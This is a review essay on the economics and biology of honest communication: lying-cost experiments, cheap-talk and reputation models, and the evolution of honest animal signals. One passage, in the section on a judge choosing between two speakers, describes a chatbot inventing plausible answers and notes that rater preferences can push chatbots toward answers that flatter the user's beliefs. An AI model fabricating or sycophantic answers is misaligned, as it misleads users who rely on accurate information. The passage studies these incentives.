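The last column comes from a simulation in which evaluators treat every accurate report as proof that the reporter was truthful and every inaccurate one as proof that he lied. At 0.8, saying "blue" regardless of the shell is right four times in five, so these evaluators come to think that reporters are honest. When a "blue" turns out wrong, they then attribute the error to the urn rather than to lying. The simulation reproduces the stronger reaction at 0.8, though its evaluators rate correct reports too highly. Evaluators who learned properly from the same rounds would have reacted less at 0.8. Meloso and colleagues mention another explanation, that evaluators were willing to lose money to punish inaccuracy when they noticed more lying.

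The evaluators' errors reduced the gain from lying. If evaluators had known how often reporters lied, lying about an orange shell at 0.8 would have gained reporters about 22 points instead of 10. Part of the difference arises because evaluators judged a wrong "blue" too harshly, and most of the rest because they judged a wrong "orange" too leniently. They rated a wrong "orange" at 17 per cent on average, although it proves that the urn was uninformative. Meloso and colleagues suggest that making experts' accuracy more prominent could encourage this kind of overreaction and so improve reporting. But the incentive to report honestly would weaken again if clients learned to correct their mistake.

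### Two speakers and a judge who chooses

In the models so far, the receiver's belief is the expert's reward. Often the receiver must also act on that belief, such as by hiring one of two candidates. Hörner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, study a judge who hears two speakers at once and picks one. One is an expert who knows the state exactly, and the other is a quack who knows nothing. Both speakers want only to be picked. The judge wants to pick the expert and has a rough idea of the truth herself.

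The state is a number between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely. Suppose the judge sees it with an error between −0.5 and 0.5, also with every value equally likely. She can then rule out any claim more than 0.5 away from what she saw. A truthful expert always passes. A quack who claims 0 passes half the time, and one who claims 1 passes only a quarter of the time, because the judge is more likely to see values near the middle of the range.

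If only one claim passes, the judge picks that speaker. If she tosses a coin when both pass, the quack does best by claiming 0, which brings back the usual bias towards the expected answer. In the equilibrium that is best for her, she instead favours the more extreme claim when both pass. The quack then spreads his claims evenly over the whole range, matching the distribution of true states, and the expert tells the truth.

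Every claim the quack uses must win equally often, here about 21 per cent of the time. A claim of 0 that passes the test must therefore win 42 per cent of the time, and a claim near 1 must win 83 per cent. The expert doesn't exaggerate to benefit from this, because the judge might be able to rule out a false claim. The judge picks the expert 79 per cent of the time. If her own error could be as large as 1, she would pick him only 67 per cent of the time, so a judge who knows more is better at finding the expert.

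The judge loses nothing by favouring extreme claims, because when two claims pass, each speaker is equally likely to be the expert. In the earlier models, the evaluator cannot favour either of two experts she thinks equally able, because they automatically get the same reward. Hörner and Onuchic prove that the judge could not do better by committing to a procedure in advance. The expert remains truthful in their extensions to less evenly spread states and to experts with imperfect information, although the quack may then make more moderate claims.

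The model's main application is training chatbots with human raters who compare two answers. One chatbot has the relevant information, and the other makes up something plausible. In the model, all the false answers come from the second chatbot, and comparison alone keeps the first truthful.

This requires raters to break ties in favour of the less expected answer, and their own payoff gives them no reason to do so. Hörner and Onuchic cite Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found in human preference data that raters tend to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs. Raters with that habit would favour the more expected of two plausible answers. This strengthens the quack's reason to give that answer and can give the informed chatbot a reason to give it too.

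## Aversion to lying and what people do in experiments

The senders discussed so far mostly told the truth because it earned them trust, reputation or later influence. But some people also seem to dislike lying itself. In the experiment by Meloso and colleagues, more than a third of plans were truthful even where a lie would have raised the reporter's rating. A lying cost is a loss that the sender suffers from making a false report, whatever the receiver does next.

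Suppose that calling a bad proposal good costs the sender c in the repeated accept-or-refuse game. A lie that the receiver believes now gains him only 1 − c, so he tells the truth if

1 − c ≤ d × 0.4δ/(1 − δ),

where d is again the chance that a lie comes to light. At c = 0.5, with every lie exposed, δ has to be at least 0.556 instead of 0.714. If lies never come to light, the right-hand side is 0. A sender with c = 0.5 then lies however patient he is, while one whose cost is 1 or more tells the truth even to a stranger he will never meet again. So an experimenter who wants to find lying costs should remove the consequences of lying and see how much honesty is left.

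### Reports that nobody can check

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008) had subjects roll a die in private and paid them based only on the roll they reported. The experimenters could not identify individual liars, but they knew what distribution of reports to expect from honest people. One in six subjects should roll the number that pays least, so if only 6.5 per cent report it, about 6 × 6.5 = 39 per cent are honest. This assumes that nobody lies to earn less and that people are as honest after a bad roll as after a good one. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi estimated that 39 per cent of subjects were fully honest and about 20 per cent lied as much as possible. Many of the rest lied without claiming the best roll.

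*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies of this kind, with more than 44,000 subjects in 47 countries. On average, subjects gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. On a die that pays its face value, reports would average 3.5 if everyone were honest and 6 if everyone lied to earn the most. The overall result corresponds to an average of about 4.1.

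Larger stakes hardly changed how much people lied, although the maximum gain ranged from a few cents to 50 dollars. Repeating the task did not increase lying either, and reports were lower in studies that repeated it. In nearly all the die-roll treatments, subjects reported the second-best number more often than the one time in six expected from honest reports, so partial lying is common too.

### Being honest and looking honest

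These results alone do not prove that people are averse to lying itself. Subjects who report the best roll may worry that the experimenter will think they lied, even though nobody can prove it. This wish to appear honest would also explain partial lies, because a five looks less suspicious than a six.

Abeler and colleagues ran new experiments with about 1,600 students to separate the explanations. In one experiment, each subject drew a chip from an envelope in private and reported whether it was worth £4 or £10. The £10 chips made up 10 per cent of the total in the first version and 60 per cent in the second. Of the subjects who drew £4, an estimated 39 per cent lied in the first version and 67 per cent in the second. If only an aversion to lying restrained subjects, the two rates would be equal, because the lie and the gain are the same in both versions.

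The wish to appear honest can explain the difference. When £10 chips were rare, 45 per cent of subjects claimed to have drawn one, and at most about 22 per cent of those claims were true. When the chips were common, 87 per cent claimed one, and at most about 69 per cent of those claims were true. Suppose a subject gains £6 by falsely claiming £10, but any lie reduces his satisfaction by the equivalent of £2, plus £6 times the probability that an observer would assign to his having lied. By lying, he loses 2 + 0.78 × 6 = £6.68 in the first version and 2 + 0.31 × 6 = £3.86 in the second, so he lies only in the second.

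A second experiment tested whether people copy what they think others do. Abeler and colleagues led one group to expect that 41 per cent of earlier subjects had reported £10, and another to expect 62 per cent. The first group then reported £10 in 55 per cent of cases and the second in 49 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The samples were too small to rule out a modest effect, but the conformity models that Abeler and colleagues considered predict a large one.

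In a third, a computer made the draw, so the experimenters could see which reports were false, though the payment procedure kept them from linking a report to a person. Subjects exaggerated significantly less than when the draw was private. A pure aversion to lying cannot explain this either, since it would be equally strong whether or not anyone could see the lie.

The wish to appear honest does not explain the results by itself. People who cared only about money and appearances would often all give the same report, and that never happened in the 90 studies. Of the many models that Abeler and colleagues compared, only two passed all the tests, and both combine a preference for being honest with a preference for being seen as honest. Honest behaviour is therefore evidence of an aversion to lying, but attributing all the honesty to that aversion overestimates its strength. The honesty that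 comes from wanting to appear honest may disappear when a lie looks plausible.

### Lies at another person's expense

In the die-roll studies, the money usually comes from the experimenter and no receiver acts on the report. In *Deception*, Gneezy (2005) paired each sender with a receiver who could lose by believing him. Only the sender knew what each of two options would pay them both. He sent the receiver a message claiming that one option would earn her more, and she chose between them without ever learning what the other would have paid. In a control condition, other subjects chose how to divide the money without sending a message, so they had no opportunity to lie.

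| Sender's gain from a successful lie | Receiver's loss | Senders who lied | Controls who took the selfish option | First share divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% | 55% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% | 40% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | 90% | 58% |

Subjects were less willing to take the money when they had to lie for it. They lied less when the lie hurt the receiver more, and more when they gained more from it. Gneezy concluded that people weigh a lie by its consequences. Hurkens and Kartik (2009), in *Would I lie to you?*, interpret the same data differently. The controls show that many people do not want the selfish outcome when it costs someone else $10, so they have no reason to lie for it. Among people who do want it, about half lie in every row, and the differences between rows are small enough to be chance. The data therefore fit a population in which some people never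 lie and the others lie whenever they prefer the result.

Guilt could also explain why senders tell the truth. Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg (2013), in *Deception*, argue that Gneezy's results fit people who feel bad about letting someone down rather than about saying something false. Such a sender would be truthful only while he thought the receiver was counting on him.

Appearances seem to matter less in Gneezy's game. *Dishonesty under scrutiny* (van de Ven and Villeval, 2015) added an observer and found that senders lied just as often when the observer learned who they were. One possible reason is that the experimenters can always see whether a message is false, so a sender who minds being seen to lie is already being watched before an observer is added.

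Hongbin Cai and Joseph Tao-yi Wang, in *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2006), tested Crawford and Sobel's model of a biased sender. Senders saw one of five numbers and sent a message about it. As the theory predicts, the messages carried less information when the sender's bias was larger. But they carried more than even the most informative equilibrium allows, and receivers relied on them more than equilibrium predicts. Messages conveyed some information even when the bias was so large that babbling was the only equilibrium.

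An aversion to lying would produce this result, but so would limited reasoning, the explanation Cai and Wang explore. For example, a sender might always add 2 to the true number because he expects the receiver to take him literally. He feels no reluctance to lie, yet anyone who knows his habit can work out the true number. Overcommunication is not universal either. Cabrales and colleagues found more miscommunication than earlier cheap-talk experiments had. They attribute it to senders who would rather lie than earn less than the receiver, even though some of these senders seem averse to lying.

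### Inflated language

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* analyses communication when senders dislike lying and both sides reason correctly. Kartik adds to Crawford and Sobel's model a cost of lying that rises at an increasing rate as the claim moves further from the truth. This cost may come from a dislike of lying, the work of falsifying accounts or the risk of a penalty after an audit, so the model covers both honesty that comes from conscience and honesty that comes from practical consequences.

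In the earlier example, the state t lies between 0 and 1 and the sender wants the action t + 0.1. Suppose that claiming x now also reduces his payoff by (x − t)², on top of his loss from the receiver's action. In equilibrium, he exaggerates by almost exactly 0.1 over most of the range, and the receiver subtracts 0.1 from his claim. For example, a sender who sees 0.5 claims 0.6, and the receiver chooses 0.5.

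He would like to stop exaggerating, but he would lose more by telling the truth. If he truthfully said 0.5, she would choose 0.4, which is 0.2 below what he wants, so he would lose 0.04. If he claims 0.6, he loses 0.02 in total, 0.01 from her action and 0.01 from the lie. Claiming 0.7 would get him exactly the action he wants, but he would lose 0.04 from the larger lie. He therefore stops at 0.6, whereas with cheap talk there was no point at which he would stop exaggerating.

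No one can claim more than 1, so senders who see states near the top have less room to exaggerate. With these numbers, senders who see states above about 0.86 all make the highest claim, and the receiver cannot tell them apart. She knows the state exactly almost everywhere else, so her expected loss is about 0.0002, compared with 0.031 in the two-message cheap-talk equilibrium. If lying cost half as much, the usual exaggeration would double to 0.2 and about a quarter of senders would make the highest claim. Kartik proves that reports approach the literal truth as the cost of lying becomes very large.

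So nearly every report here is false, yet the receiver learns nearly all of the information. The sender bears the cost of lying without deceiving anyone, much as Spence's students bear the cost of an education that teaches them nothing. Kartik gives the example of brokerage analysts, who tend to inflate their ratings of shares that their own firm is underwriting. Clients who know this can discount the ratings, but those who take them literally will pay too much.

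### Repeated dealings in the laboratory

If some people already dislike lying, repeated dealings should make them even more truthful. Wilson and Vespa (2020), in *Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future*, tested this in a game where a project is equally likely to be good or bad. The sender knows which it is and recommends investing or not. The receiver then invests fully, partially or not at all, and learns whether the project was good. With payoffs scaled so that the best result is 1, the sender gets 1 from full investment, 1/3 from partial investment and 0 from none, whether the project is good or bad. The receiver gets 1 for investing fully in a good project or not at all in a bad one, 2/3 for investing partially in either, and 0 for investing fully in a bad project or not at all in a good one. Without information, she therefore invests partially. After each round, the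 game continued with probability 3/4, so the players could always expect three more rounds on average.

Three expected future rounds are too few to support honesty if the receiver takes all the benefit. If the sender is truthful and the receiver invests only in good projects, he averages 1/2 a round, compared with 1/3 from babbling. Lying about a bad project gains him 1 now, and he loses 3 × 1/6 = 1/2 from the babbling that follows. If she also invests partially when he admits that a project is bad, he averages 2/3 a round. A lie then gains him only 2/3, and he loses 3 × 1/3 = 1 from the babbling that follows, so he tells the truth. She averages 5/6, still more than the 2/3 she gets from babbling. Wilson and Vespa call this payment for bad news an information rent.

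Most pairs did not find this arrangement. Senders almost always recommended a project when it was good, so their honesty can be judged only from their reports on bad projects. The estimates in Wilson and Vespa's online appendix imply that senders admitted a project was bad about 21 per cent of the time when partners changed every round and 32 per cent when partners stayed the same, but the difference is not statistically significant. In the last eight of the 15 games, senders with fixed partners told the truth about bad projects only 26 per cent of the time.

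Receivers were right to be wary. When senders report this way, a recommendation to invest is correct 57 per cent of the time, but full investment pays only if the recommendation is correct more than 67 per cent of the time. Receivers invested partially after 69 per cent of recommendations, so the typical pair was close to babbling.

Fixed partners removed most of the penalty for honesty. With fixed partners, senders whose first project was bad went on to average about 0.43 a round if they lied about it and 0.41 if they admitted it. When partners changed every round, the figures were 0.46 and 0.27. A reputation for honesty thus roughly made up for what senders lost by admitting a bad project, but it did not earn them more than lying did.

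Wilson and Vespa then tried several changes, with these results for the last eight games:

| Fixed partners | Truthful about bad projects | Full investment after "invest" | Partial investment after "don't invest" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 26% | 25% | 39% |
| Receiver also sees what the sender would have said in the other state | 32% | 30% | 38% |
| Players can transfer money | 57% | 47% | 12% |
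| Players can chat | 80% | 83% | 73% |

Letting receivers see the sender's whole plan made little difference, so trouble recognising honest senders was not their main problem. Letting the players chat made a large difference. About three quarters of the conversations mentioned the information-rent arrangement, and games in which it was mentioned were about 50 percentage points more likely to be fully efficient. Only about 7 per cent of those conversations mentioned punishment. The folk theorem does not determine which of many outcomes will occur, and here the players needed to agree on how to share the gains before honesty became common.

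Receivers do worse when a sender has a reason to build up trust and then betray it. In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2020) had pairs play 20 rounds of a game like Sobel's, in which the sender may be a friend or an enemy. One sender in five was a computer that always told the truth, and the rest were people who gained from misleading the receiver. The receiver learned after each round whether the message had been true. The fifth round counted five times as much as any other.

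About 28 per cent of the human senders told the truth four times and then lied in the fifth round, compared with an equilibrium prediction of 14 per cent. The predicted share rose to 18 per cent when the fifth round counted ten times as much and fell to 7.5 per cent when only one sender in ten was a computer, but the observed share stayed at roughly a quarter in both cases. Senders who used this tactic earned more than the others, and most receivers were no more cautious in the fifth round after four true messages.

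Ettinger and Jehiel attribute the misplaced trust to a simple mistake. Receivers knew that human senders lied about half the time overall. A receiver might infer that every human sender lies with probability 0.5 in each round. Four true messages in a row would then be rare from a human, so after seeing them she would raise her probability that the sender is the computer from 0.2 to 0.8 and expect a lie in the fifth round with probability 0.1. In the model that Ettinger and Jehiel fit to the data, a quarter of human senders deliberately wait until the fifth round to lie, and the correct probability of a lie in that round is about 0.5.

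Because of her mistake, the sender earns more by waiting to lie. In each round he earns the square of the distance between her action and the true state (0 or 1). If he lies at once and she ignores him from then on, he earns about 2.4 over the first five rounds. If he waits until the fifth round to lie, he earns about 0.4 in the first four and 5 × 0.9² = 4.05 in the fifth. Many of the true messages in this experiment came from people who were preparing to lie, so these messages are not evidence of an aversion to lying.

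Reputation can also change the kind of lie people tell. In a financial-market experiment, Tergiman and Villeval found that senders with a reputation to protect replaced detectable lies with deniable ones. An observer who counted only exposed lies would have thought that reputation had made the senders more honest.

### When receivers do not know the lying cost

Since people differ so much, a receiver usually cannot know how much a particular sender minds lying. Pei (2023), in *Repeated communication with private lying costs*, studies a patient sender who plays the accept-or-refuse game with a series of receivers. Each receiver sees every earlier report and whether it was true. The sender loses c whenever his recommendation is false, and only he knows c.

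Suppose first that c is below 1 for every possible sender, so each would lie to a receiver who believed him. If receivers knew a sender's cost, he could average at most 0.4, the same as if he always told the truth. When they don't know it, he can do better by behaving like a sender who minds lying more than he does. As the highest cost that receivers consider possible approaches 1, each sender's best equilibrium payoff approaches what he could earn by committing to the two-thirds rule, which is 0.8 − 0.4c. A sender with c = 0.5 could get close to 0.6, and one who doesn't mind lying at all could get close to 0.8.

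Without a lying cost, a sender had to lose 1 in later trust for each lie that receivers acted on. A sender with a lying cost of 0.95 gains only 0.05 from a lie, so a very small punishment is enough to keep him from always lying. Receivers can therefore believe a sender who behaves as he does, even though he sometimes lies, and senders with lower lying costs can gain by imitating him. The sender with the highest lying cost has no one more trustworthy to imitate, so he still gets at most 0.4.

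The receivers gain little from this, since the two-thirds rule gives them an average payoff of 0. The belief that a sender may have scruples can therefore help him profit from lying.

Pei also considers ethical senders, whose cost of lying is above 1 and who would rather tell a trusting receiver the truth. Their presence does not harm the other senders if each sender can first state, in a separate, costless message, whether he is ethical. Senders who say they are ethical then always report truthfully, and the rest play as before.

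If the sender can only make recommendations, the outcome changes when he might be a saint who would never lie. Without that possibility, an ethical sender with a lying cost of 1.2 might accept an equilibrium in which he sometimes lies, at a net loss of 0.2 each time, if receivers would otherwise distrust him. But if he is patient, he can now imitate the saint, tell the truth every time and secure about 0.4, so he has no reason to accept less. Senders with costs below 1 then cannot lie while still passing for ethical, and they can no longer earn as much as they could by committing to a rule. Pei shows that they can reach that payoff only if the highest possible cost is below a certain limit. Being thought more scrupulous can therefore either raise or lower a sender's payoff. Pei regards the main result as a proof of concept, because it concerns the sender's best equilibrium in one special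 class of games.

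## How honest signalling evolves and how reputations spread

Game theorists usually assume that senders and receivers work out their best replies. Nestlings don't do this when they beg for food, yet their begging tells parents something about their need, even though the parents cannot see how hungry they are. Biologists explain this by supposing that animals inherit ways of signalling and responding, and that the ways that produce more surviving offspring become more common. The same reasoning applies to people who copy whatever seems to work for others. Even if honest signalling would survive once everyone practised it, a population that starts with other behaviour may never reach it, a problem that reasoning players don't face in quite the same form.

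### Stable strategies and spreading strategies

Let u(x, y) be the average payoff of an individual with strategy x who meets one with strategy y. A strategy s is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy t, one of two conditions holds:

- u(s, s) > u(t, s), so a rare mutant does worse against the common type than the common type does against itself; or
- u(s, s) = u(t, s) and u(s, t) > u(t, t), so the mutant does equally well against the common type, but the common type does better against mutants than they do against each other.

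In a game with separate roles, such as sender and receiver, this means that each side would do strictly worse by switching.

John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the idea in 1973, and much of the biology of signalling consists of looking for such strategies. Huttegger and Zollman, in *Methodology in Biological Game Theory*, object that the definition describes a population that has already arrived. To find out where a population will go, they use the replicator dynamics, the simplest model of strategies spreading by success:

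dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that uses strategy i, fᵢ is the average payoff of that strategy against the current population, and f̄ is the average payoff across the population. A strategy's share grows when its payoff is above average and shrinks when it is below. The model assumes that the population is very large, that its members meet at random, and that no new strategies appear by mutation.

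Babbling is never evolutionarily stable, because a receiver who would respond to a message that nobody sends does just as well as one who would ignore it. Under the replicator dynamics, however, a population near a babbling outcome can stay there indefinitely.

### The Sir Philip Sidney game

Maynard Smith devised the Sir Philip Sidney game in 1991 to study honest requests. He named it after the Elizabethan soldier who, while dying, is said to have given his water to a man in greater need. One individual, who may or may not be needy, can ask for a resource. The other holds the resource and decides whether to give it up, without being able to see the need. Biologists usually picture the first as a chick and the second as its parent.

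Suppose the chick is needy with probability 0.4. Going without food lowers a needy chick's chance of survival by 0.8 and a healthy chick's by 0.3, and feeding the chick lowers the parent's by 0.3. Because the chick and parent are related, each values the other's survival half as much as its own. Food is worth 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 to a needy chick, and the other values are calculated the same way.

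| State of the chick | Chick's gain from food | Parent's gain from feeding it |
|---|---|---|
| Needy | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Healthy | 0.15 | −0.15 |

This is close to the accept-or-refuse game. The chick always wants food, but the parent wants to feed it only when it is needy. If she doesn't know whether it is needy, her expected payoff from feeding it is 0.4 × 0.10 − 0.6 × 0.15 = −0.05, so she refuses.

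The traditional solution is Amotz Zahavi's handicap principle, which holds that signals are honest because they are costly. If begging costs the chick more than 0.15 and less than 0.65, only a needy chick gains by begging, and honest begging is evolutionarily stable. But the cost can cancel the benefit of honesty. At a cost of 0.2, the parent gains 0.10 from feeding a needy chick but loses half of 0.2, also 0.10, because begging has weakened her offspring. She does no better than if the chick had stayed silent and she had never fed it.

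*Honesty through repeated interactions* (Rich and Zollman, 2015) reports that biologists have found clear evidence that begging conveys need but little evidence that it is costly, especially in birds.

### Only liars need to pay

Signalling can stay honest without any penalty for truthful signallers, because the penalty for lying deters false claims. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, give an extreme example in which an animal can advertise any quality up to its true one without penalty but dies if it claims more. Every animal then signals truthfully and incurs no penalty. They show that less drastic penalties can work too, as long as the penalty rises steeply enough just above the true quality. In the begging game, it would be enough if begging carried no penalty for a needy chick and a penalty of more than 0.15 for a healthy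 one.

A later paper, *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, extends the argument to honest signals that benefit the signaller even apart from the receiver's response. Measuring what honest animals give up to signal therefore reveals little about why they are honest. To find out, an experimenter would have to make an animal exaggerate and see what happens to it.

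For signalling to stay honest, lying must harm the signaller while telling the truth does little harm. The physical effort or danger of signalling often cannot create this difference. If begging noise attracts predators, for example, a hungry chick that begs runs the same risk as a well-fed one.

Male sparrows have dark throat patches that indicate fighting ability and are almost no burden to grow. A weak bird with a large patch gets attacked. Lachmann and colleagues contrast the sparrow with the peacock, whose tail advertises a genetic quality that shows only later, in his offspring. A sparrow can test a rival's patch by fighting him, but a peahen has to choose a mate before she can check his quality. They therefore predict signals that place little burden on the sender where interests coincide or receivers can check the claim, and burdensome signals elsewhere.

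Penalties that receivers impose have another advantage. When a signal is physically demanding to produce, any signaller who finds an easier way to produce it benefits, and a series of such discoveries can make the signal unreliable. Signallers can't reduce a penalty this way when it depends on how others react. However, misunderstandings can hurt them, because a sparrow's rival responds to the patch it thinks it saw. If rivals often misread patches, honest birds also get into damaging fights, so precise signals become more valuable.

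In human language, the penalty for a false claim has to depend on the whole sentence and on whom it harms. In an example by Lachmann and colleagues, a man asks a relative for one, two or three goats, rabbits or apples. If the word "two" carried a penalty large enough to stop him asking for a second goat he didn't need, it would also stop him asking for two apples when he did need them. A dealer who says that a car does 30 miles to the gallon when it does 20 can expect an angry customer, but one who says that it does 10 probably can't, although both claims are equally false.

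They leave open why anyone would take the trouble to punish. Moderate punishment also may not remove all deception. *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling* describes a model with three castes, loosely based on paper wasps. The middle caste can pretend to be stronger or weaker than it is, and only very severe punishment over a long time eliminated this deception.

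### Repetition as the source of the cost

A parent cannot check whether a chick was hungry, so the reasoning about sparrows and peacocks implies that the chick's begging should be costly. Rich and Zollman show how repetition can make lying costly even though the parent knows only how often the chick begs and never catches a lie.

In the model, the chick begs with probability y when it is needy and z when it is healthy. If it is needy in 40% of rounds, it begs in a share F = 0.4y + 0.6z of all rounds. The parent feeds the chick when it begs as long as F is no higher than a limit x, which she sets. If F is higher, she ignores all its begging.

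Suppose the limit is 0.4, equal to the frequency of need. To stay within it, a chick that begs once when healthy must keep quiet once when needy, which gains it 0.15 and loses it 0.65. If it goes over the limit, it loses all its food. Its best strategy is therefore complete honesty, begging whenever it is needy and never when it is healthy (y = 1 and z = 0), even if begging does the chick no harm. The limit works like the quota in the section on claims that are never checked.

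The parent must also be willing to go along with the arrangement. With these numbers, Rich and Zollman's conditions are

y/z ≥ 2.25 ≥ (1 − y)/(1 − z),

where 2.25 = (0.6 × 0.15)/(0.4 × 0.10) compares what the parent could lose on healthy chicks with what she could gain on needy ones. The left-hand condition requires begging to be a good enough sign of need that she would rather respond to it than never feed the chick. The right-hand one requires silence to be a good enough sign of health that she would rather not feed it every time. (If z is 0, the left-hand condition holds automatically.)

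Many limits satisfy both conditions. If the parent tolerates begging in only 20 per cent of rounds, a needy chick begs half the time and goes hungry the other half. If the parent tolerates it in two thirds of rounds, a healthy chick begs 44 per cent of the time, and the parent gains nothing from listening. Every limit in between also gives an equilibrium. As with patient players who discover every lie, repetition makes honesty one of many possible outcomes.

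The honest equilibrium is also less secure than an evolutionarily stable one. While every chick begs in 40 per cent of rounds, a parent who would tolerate 60 per cent does as well as a stricter one, so lenient parents can become common by chance. Chicks that beg too much then do better than honest ones. Rich and Zollman claim only that neither side gains by changing its behaviour, which is true but does not rule out this drift.

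The limit is also unfair to unusual chicks, because a sickly chick that really is hungry 60 per cent of the time looks the same as a healthy one that lies.

### Why a stable outcome may be out of reach

In the earlier example where a chick loses 0.2 by begging, honesty is evolutionarily stable. But if only 30 per cent of parents respond to begging, a needy chick that begs can expect to gain 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195, which is less than the 0.2 it loses, so begging becomes rarer. As begging becomes rarer, parents who respond to it have less and less advantage over those who don't. The population can end up silent, even though honest begging would have been stable if enough parents had responded at the start.

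Huttegger and Zollman applied the replicator dynamics to the Sir Philip Sidney game with conflicting interests and a signal costly enough to make honesty the only evolutionarily stable outcome. Random starting populations were still more likely to end up without communication, and in some cases fewer than 20 per cent reached honest signalling. They think this weakens the handicap explanation even as an account of stability, because if the cost that keeps signalling stable also makes it very unlikely to evolve, something else probably explains the signals biologists observe.

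Shared interests don't guarantee communication either. With two equally likely states and two signals, practically every starting population learns to communicate perfectly. With three equally likely states and three signals, about 5 per cent settle on a code that doesn't distinguish all three states. If one of two states is nine times as likely as the other, many populations never develop a code, because always preparing for the likely state already does well.

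Some populations end up partly honest. Suppose begging lowers a chick's payoff by only 0.06, too little to deter a healthy chick that is certain to be fed. In one equilibrium, needy chicks always beg, healthy ones beg 44 per cent of the time, and parents respond to 40 per cent of requests. Food is worth 0.15 to a healthy chick, so its expected gain from begging is 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06, which exactly offsets the loss. In an actual population, this could mean that some healthy chicks bluff and others don't.

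Learning from experience gives similar results. In *Honesty and deception in populations of selfish, adaptive individuals*, Catteeuw and Manderick had 100 simulated individuals play the game repeatedly and favour the actions that had brought the highest payoffs. Honest signalling did not appear in most of the cases where it was stable. The population usually settled on giving without any signal, which leaves both sides at least as well off and spares one side the effort of asking. In the begging example, this would happen if the chick were needy 70 per cent of the time. If the parent always fed a silent chick, the parent would gain 0.025 a round and the chick 0.5, compared with 0 and 0.315 when begging lowers the chick's payoff by 0.2.

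They also found that signalling could be partly honest even where honest signalling was not stable. In one case, needy individuals almost always signalled, healthy ones bluffed about half the time, and receivers mostly gave.

In *Maynard Smith revisited*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025) use a newer simulation with learning agents to draw a stronger conclusion, that the game provides no incentive for honest signalling. Their agents mostly learned to give without a signal, or to keep the resource where the payoffs favoured that. But they report results for a sender who is always needy and for one who never is. In either case the sender's need is fixed, so a message would give the receiver no information and she can learn what to do without one.

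They are right that the probability of need does not affect whether honest signalling is stable once it exists, but wrong that it makes no difference to what a parent should do without such signalling. With the numbers used here, she gains 0.10 from feeding a chick that is always needy but loses 0.05 on average from feeding one that is needy 40 per cent of the time. The simulation therefore adds to the evidence that giving without asking is an important alternative, but it does not show whether honesty can emerge when need is private.

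Bergstrom and Lachmann showed in *Signalling Among Relatives. III. Talk is cheap* that relatives in the Sir Philip Sidney game can signal honestly at no cost under very general conditions, and that everyone prefers these free signals to costly ones. The free signals convey limited information because individuals with somewhat different needs send the same one. They resemble the coarse messages of Crawford and Sobel's biased sender.

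### Monkeys that stop listening

The arguments from repetition assume that receivers keep track of who is unreliable. Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth tested this on wild vervet monkeys in Kenya, in *Assessment of Meaning and the Detection of Unreliable Signals by Vervet Monkeys* (1988). Vervets have two different-sounding calls about neighbouring groups, a "wrr" and a "chutter", and they give the chutter when an encounter becomes aggressive. Cheney and Seyfarth repeatedly played one monkey's wrr to another from a hidden loudspeaker when no other group was near. The listener gradually stopped responding.

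They then played the same caller's chutter, which sounds quite different but also refers to another group. The listener largely ignored that too, but responded much as usual when the chutter came from a different monkey. In a similar test with predator alarms, listeners who had come to ignore a caller's false leopard alarms still responded to her eagle alarms. Vervets thus seem to judge a caller's reliability separately for each subject, and to go by what a call means as well as how it sounds.

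Nobody has shown that this keeps vervets honest. The false calls came from a loudspeaker, so the caller had not lied, and the experiment did not measure whether being ignored harmed her or changed her behaviour.

It is also doubtful whether ignoring a caller is punishment. A sparrow that attacks a cheat risks injury, so biologists have to explain why it attacks, whereas a vervet that ignores a useless call saves herself the effort of looking up. She need not want to deter anyone or think that the caller meant to deceive her. But the effect on the caller is much the same as punishment, because she no longer gains anything from a signal that nobody believes.

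In the begging game, whether a parent ignores a chick out of self-interest or as punishment depends on how often it begs. If the chick begs in more than two thirds of rounds, the parent loses on average by responding, so ignoring it is in her interest. If it begs in 50 per cent of rounds, she still benefits from responding, since she gains 0.04 a round on its honest requests and loses only 0.015 on the others. Refusing to feed it then hurts them both, which makes the refusal punishment in the full sense. Rich and Zollman's honest equilibrium depends on such punishment, because the parent has to stop responding as soon as begging exceeds 40 per cent. She is therefore tempted to forgive, just like a receiver who has threatened permanent disbelief.

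Receivers who disbelieve a signaller only when disbelief benefits them can fail to deter lies if ignoring a true signal would be very harmful. If ignoring a real leopard does a monkey 100 times as much harm as running up a tree, she should keep running as long as more than one alarm in a hundred is true. A caller could therefore lie about leopards for a long time before other monkeys had reason to ignore its alarms.

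The evidence from other species is mixed. Rich and Zollman cite experiments in which ground squirrels and rhesus monkeys also adjusted to unreliable callers, and one in which meerkats did not. Common cuckoo chicks exploit their reed warbler foster parents by calling more often than the warblers' own young do, which gets them more food. Most experiments on begging stay within the natural range, so they don't show how a parent would respond to a chick that begged far too much.

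### Reputation at second hand

A vervet judges callers by what she has heard herself. In a large human group, people often deal with someone they have never met and must rely on what others say about him. But the listener cannot check this gossip either. If a reputation for honesty depends on such reports, something has to keep them honest, as well as any reports about the people who make them.

Biologists study this problem mainly through cooperation. In indirect reciprocity, people help those who have helped others, so helpers get help back from third parties. Most models assume that everyone knows, or is truthfully told, who has helped whom. In *Tit for Tattling*, Odouard and Price (2022) drop this assumption and let gossip evolve along with helping.

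In the first model, everyone meets a new partner each round. Each person can help the other, who gains more than the helper loses. For example, the helper might lose 1 and the other person gain 3. Each then tags the other as "good" or "bad", and that person's next partner sees the tag. The tags have no meaning until people use them consistently.

Odouard and Price focus on a strategy called stern judging. People who follow it help those with a good tag and refuse to help those with a bad one. They then give a good tag to anyone who acted by the same rule and a bad tag to anyone who did not. Refusing to help someone with a bad tag therefore earns a good tag, and helping them earns a bad one. Under a simpler rule that treats every refusal as bad, people would damage their own reputations by punishing the uncooperative.

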